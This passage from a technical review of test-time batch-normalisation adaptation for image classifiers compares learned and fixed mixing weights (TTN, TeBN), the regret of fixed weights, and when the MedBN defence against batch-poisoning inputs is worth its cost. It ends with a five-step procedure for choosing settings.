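| Sketches | 82.0% → 73.0% | 56.4% → 51.5% |
| Infographics | 89.6% → 85.1% | 77.9% → 94.3% |
| Quick line drawings | 99.2% → 99.8% | 98.4% → 99.4% |

Settings tuned on noise and blur helped on four quite different styles, but on infographics they raised the larger network's error by 16 points. Rusak and colleagues suspect that a network that makes so many mistakes at the start learns from poor predictions. That can't be the whole reason, because the 50-layer network started with a higher error on infographics and still improved. Rusak and colleagues acknowledge that their way of choosing settings may not work for every shift in practice.

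These results show that the chosen settings usually help, but not how much better the best settings would have been. Cygert and colleagues measured that gap for settings chosen on a different benchmark. Those settings were at least as good as the median setting in 22 of 30 combinations of method and dataset, but matched the settings chosen with all test labels in only one. The gap was sometimes large. On CIFAR-100-C, SAR reached 45.7% accuracy with settings chosen on ImageNet-C, compared with 60.0% with the best settings and 53.6% for the unadapted network.

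The two benchmarks use the same corruption types, so the loss probably comes from differences in network, image size and classes. Rusak and colleagues avoided part of the problem by tuning separately for small images, using the held-out corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. It therefore seems safer for operators to tune settings on their own network and images, with substitute corruptions applied, than to copy settings from a public benchmark.

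Neither study tuned the mixing weight τ. The four held-out corruption types may be too few for tuning it, because they don't include fog or reduced contrast. In Nandy and colleagues' tests, the robust ImageNet network depended most on batch statistics under these two corruptions, so a weight chosen on the four types could be too high for fog and reduced contrast.

### Learning the mixing weights from altered training data

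Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *TTN*, use altered pictures to learn the mixing weights themselves. Their method, test-time normalisation (TTN), gives each channel $c$ its own weight $\tau_c$. The paper writes the formulas in terms of the batch's share, $1-\tau_c$. In the notation used here they are

$$\tilde{\mu}_c = \tau_c\,\mu_c^{\text{train}} + (1-\tau_c)\,\mu_c^{\text{batch}}$$

$$\tilde{\sigma}_c^2 = \tau_c\big(\sigma_c^{\text{train}}\big)^2 + (1-\tau_c)\big(\sigma_c^{\text{batch}}\big)^2 + \tau_c(1-\tau_c)\big(\mu_c^{\text{batch}}-\mu_c^{\text{train}}\big)^2$$

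The last term accounts for the difference between the means of the two sets of activations, so the result equals the variance of both sets pooled together. Wu and colleagues leave it out of their mixing defence. In the hypothetical channel with a natural shift of 1 and a weight of 0.6, the term raises the variance from 1 to 1.24.

TTN learns the weights in two stages, after ordinary training and before the network goes into use:

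1. It takes 1,024 training pictures and makes a copy of each with altered colours. For every channel, it calculates how the loss would change with the scale and offset, once for the original and once for the copy. If the two gradients differ a lot, the channel is sensitive to the shift. TTN expresses this as a score $d_c$ between 0 and 1 and starts with a batch share of $1-\tau_c = d_c^2$. A channel with a score of 0.8 therefore starts with $\tau_c = 0.36$.
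2. It then adjusts the weights on altered training pictures with their correct labels, while the rest of the network stays fixed. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\lVert \tau - \tau^{\text{start}} \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, and the second term, with $\lambda = 1$, keeps the weights near their starting values. Without it, the weights overfit to the batches of 200 used for learning and do worse on small batches.

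On CIFAR-10, the learned weights favour the test batch's statistics in the early layers and the training-time statistics in the deep ones. They average 0.60 over all channels, the same weight that Wu and colleagues recommend. The pattern resembles Wu and colleagues' defence, which uses only training-time statistics in the last layers. But Lim and colleagues did not attack the resulting network, and relying heavily on the batch in the early layers gives an attacker more influence there.

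### How well the learned weights carry over

The table gives error rates, with corrupted data at severity 5. The batch size was 64 for ImageNet-C and 200 for the other datasets. Schneider and colleagues' batch-size rule gives a weight of 0.56 for batches of 200 and 0.67 for batches of 64.

| Data | No adaptation | TeBN | Batch-size rule | Fixed weight of 0.9 | TTN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 18.27% | 14.49% | 12.21% | 13.78% | 11.67% |
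| CIFAR-100-C | 46.75% | 39.25% | 36.56% | 39.72% | 35.58% |
| ImageNet-C | 93.34% | 74.24% | 77.86% | 86.06% | 72.21% |
| Uncorrupted CIFAR-10 | 4.92% | 6.41% | – | – | 4.88% |

TTN has the lowest error in every row, and it avoids the loss of accuracy that TeBN causes on uncorrupted pictures. But giving each channel its own weight accounts for little of the improvement on CIFAR-10-C. When Lim and colleagues gave every channel the average weight of 0.60, the error was 12.07%, which is 2.4 points lower than TeBN's, compared with 2.8 points lower for TTN.

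In the ImageNet-C row, a weight of 0.67 raises the error by 3.6 points compared with TeBN, whereas in Wu and colleagues' grid a weight of 0.7 lowers it by about one point at severity 3. Smaller batches should favour mixing, so they don't explain the reversal. Higher severity might, but Park and colleagues found that mixing added no error at severity 5. The unadapted error of 93% is also well above the 82% that other studies report for this depth and severity, so the network or the data must have differed.

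Lim and colleagues also tested whether the alterations used for learning need to resemble the later corruption. They learned the weights from each of the 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions and tested each result on all 15. The error averaged 11.67%, the same as with their usual alterations. Error tended to be lowest when the learning and test corruptions matched, but for most test corruptions the standard deviation across the alterations was below 1 point. This is good evidence that the exact alteration matters little, though only for one network and one family of artificial corruptions.

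Lim and colleagues also tested segmentation under natural shifts. They learned the weights on street photographs from one dataset and applied them to four other datasets, two of them computer-generated, in batches of two images. TTN raised mean intersection over union by 1.0 to 3.9 points over the unadapted network on all four, while TeBN lowered it on three. On new photographs from the original dataset, TTN lowered it by 1.1 points.

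The weights carry over less well when the batches change. With CIFAR-10-C sorted by class, TTN's error was 35.75%, far below TeBN's 77.60% but about twice that of the unadapted network. On CIFAR-100-C in batches of one, TTN's error was 57.71%, compared with 46.75% without adaptation. An operator should therefore learn or test the weights on batches like those the service will receive, including in size and mix of classes.

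Weights learned for TeBN may also work poorly with other methods. On ImageNet-C with batches of 64, adding TTN to TENT raised the error from 66.56% to 71.42%, although Lim and colleagues also used a much lower learning rate for the combination. They acknowledge that the best weight varies with the shift and that fixed weights can't adjust to it.

### Regret from a fixed mixing weight

One way to judge a fixed weight is by its regret, the accuracy lost compared with the best weight for the same network and data:

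$$R_k(\tau) = \max_{t} A_k(t) - A_k(\tau)$$

Here $A_k(\tau)$ is the corruption accuracy of network and dataset pair $k$ at weight τ. Wu and colleagues' accuracy grid covers nine pairs, three networks on each of three benchmarks. On ImageNet-C, for example, the ordinary network has its highest accuracy, 53.27%, at a weight of 0.6. At 0.8 its accuracy is 52.23%, so the regret is 1.04 points. The next table gives the regret in percentage points when no layers are fixed to training-time statistics.

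| Mixing weight τ | Largest regret, all nine pairs | Average regret | Largest regret, three ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.53 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 4.62 | 2.05 | 2.49 |

The best weight ranges from 0.2 to 0.6 across the nine pairs, but accuracy changes little near its peak, so a weight of 0.5 is almost ideal for all of them. A more cautious operator could choose 0.6 and lose at most 0.9 points. Above 0.6, the largest possible loss roughly doubles with each step of 0.1. At weights from 0.5 to 0.8, the largest loss is always for the adversarially trained Engstrom network on ImageNet-C.

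These small losses are averages over 15 corruption types at severity 3, and an operator would not know in advance whether the coming corruption resembles that average. The nine pairs show how the loss varies with the network and dataset, which the operator already knows, but not how it varies between corruptions. In Nandy and colleagues' test with very heavy noise, a weight of 0.5 lowered a robust network's accuracy by at least 3.7 points, and a weight of 0.7 lowered it by at least 24.

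Higher severity doesn't always call for a lower weight, though. Lim and colleagues tried a range of constant weights on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, with a network trained with AugMix. The best weight was 0.7, and the regret was 0.37 points at 0.5, 0.41 at 0.8 and 2.45 at 0. Without adaptation, this network mislabels only 18% of the pictures, so the corruptions probably shift its activations less than those of an ordinary network. Severity matters through its effect on the particular network, which an operator can only learn by testing.

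### How often attacks must occur before MedBN pays

Regret measures only accuracy without an attack. Whether a defence is worth its cost also depends on how often attacks happen. The earlier break-even condition, $q > c/D$, is easier to apply in terms of the cost $c$ on a batch without an attack and the gain $g$, the points of error that the defence removes from a batch under attack. Since $D = c + g$, the defence lowers the average error when

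$$q > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

The table applies this to Park and colleagues' results for TeBN under indiscriminate attack. It adds CIFAR-100-C and two other networks to the earlier cases.

| Benchmark | Network | Malicious inputs out of 200 | Cost $c$ | Gain $g$ | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 26-layer ResNet | 40 | 0.27 | 8.68 | 3% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 28-layer wide ResNet | 40 | 1.06 | 7.67 | 12% |
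| CIFAR-100-C | 26-layer ResNet | 40 | 0.69 | 11.25 | 6% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 29-layer ResNeXt | 40 | 2.06 | 18.54 | 10% |
| ImageNet-C | 50-layer ResNet | 20 | 2.93 | 11.72 | 20% |

On CIFAR-10-C, changing the network raises the break-even share of attacked batches from 3% to 12%, so an operator can't simply take the figure from a published table. The attacker's share of each batch matters as much. With the 26-layer network and 10 malicious inputs per batch, attacks would have to affect 9% of batches on CIFAR-10-C and 25% on CIFAR-100-C before MedBN was worth using. With 80 malicious inputs, these figures fall to 2% and 4%.

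The calculation counts every error equally and does not account for the harm from targeted attacks. Suppose a successful targeted attack does as much harm as $w$ ordinary mistakes. MedBN's about six extra mistakes per batch on ImageNet-C are then worth accepting if more than about $6/w$ of batches contain a targeted attack, which is 0.6% when $w$ is 1,000.

The break-even share also rises if attackers learn to evade the defence. If a better attack halved MedBN's gain on ImageNet-C, the share would rise from 20% to 33%. Rifat and colleagues found MedBN largely ineffective on CIFAR-10-C against inputs prepared on ordinary batch normalisation. If its gain there fell by 90%, the share would rise from 3% to 24%. If an attack removed the gain entirely, the defence would not be worth using at any attack rate.

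### A procedure for choosing settings

The evidence suggests a five-step procedure that an operator could follow using labelled images that outsiders can't tamper with. Published results support parts of it, but none of the attack and defence studies described so far carries out all five steps, so the procedure as a whole is an inference.

1. **State the attacker's share of a batch.** Published results clearly support this step. Against the adversarially trained Salman network with TeBN, Wu and colleagues' targeted attack succeeded in 52.8% of trials with 20 malicious inputs out of 200 and in 92.5% with 40. It is an inference that the operator should plan for an unusually bad batch instead of an average one. If an attacker supplies 5% of all inputs and the service assigns them at random, a batch of 200 contains 10 malicious inputs on average, but about 4% of batches contain 16 or more.

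2. **Test a range of corruptions and severities, and clean pictures too.** The different results for heavy noise, fog and uncorrupted pictures support testing each condition separately. An operator can start with the four held-out types and add others, including the benchmark's 15 test corruptions. The rule against training on those exists to keep research comparisons fair, and an operator who isn't publishing a benchmark score has no reason to follow it. Judging a setting by its largest regret over all conditions, and not by its average accuracy, is an inference from the size of the losses that averages can hide.

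3. **Attack every candidate setting, with the defence known to the attacker.** SAFER lost most of its benefit when the attacker optimised against it, which shows why this step is necessary. For MedBN, the operator should also prepare malicious inputs on a copy with ordinary batch normalisation. Changing only the optimiser may add little. When Wu and colleagues replaced theirs with another on the CIFAR benchmarks, success rates against undefended methods changed by less than 1.5 points.

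4. **Set a limit on attack success or on accuracy loss, and optimise the other.** With a limit $a$ on the attack success rate $S$ for $m$ malicious inputs, the choice of weight is

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau}\ \max_{k}\ R_k(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(\tau, m) \le a$$

Here $k$ runs over the tested conditions for the operator's own network. Wu and colleagues did the reverse when they chose 0.6 as the highest weight that did not lower average accuracy on ImageNet-C. The operator has to set the limit on attack success by judging the potential harm, which no benchmark can do. Suppose the operator accepts a success rate of at most 25% for targeted attacks with 20 malicious inputs. An ordinary network at a weight of 0.6 exceeds this limit, with roughly 90% of attacks still succeeding. The Salman network with TeBN also exceeds it. The robust networks meet the limit at a weight of 0.6,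 where about 20% of attacks succeed. At that weight, the Salman network's corruption accuracy is 52.89%, which is 0.76 points below its best.

5. **Report the whole curve.** An operator with a different limit or a different attacker in mind needs the results for every weight, not only for the one that somebody else preferred. Wu and colleagues come close, with accuracy at eleven weights, but they measured attack success at only six weights and for one or two numbers of malicious inputs on each benchmark. The curve should also show the sampling error. A success rate of 20% has a standard error of 8 points when it comes from 25 trials and about 2 points when it comes from 375, so small differences between neighbouring weights may mean nothing.
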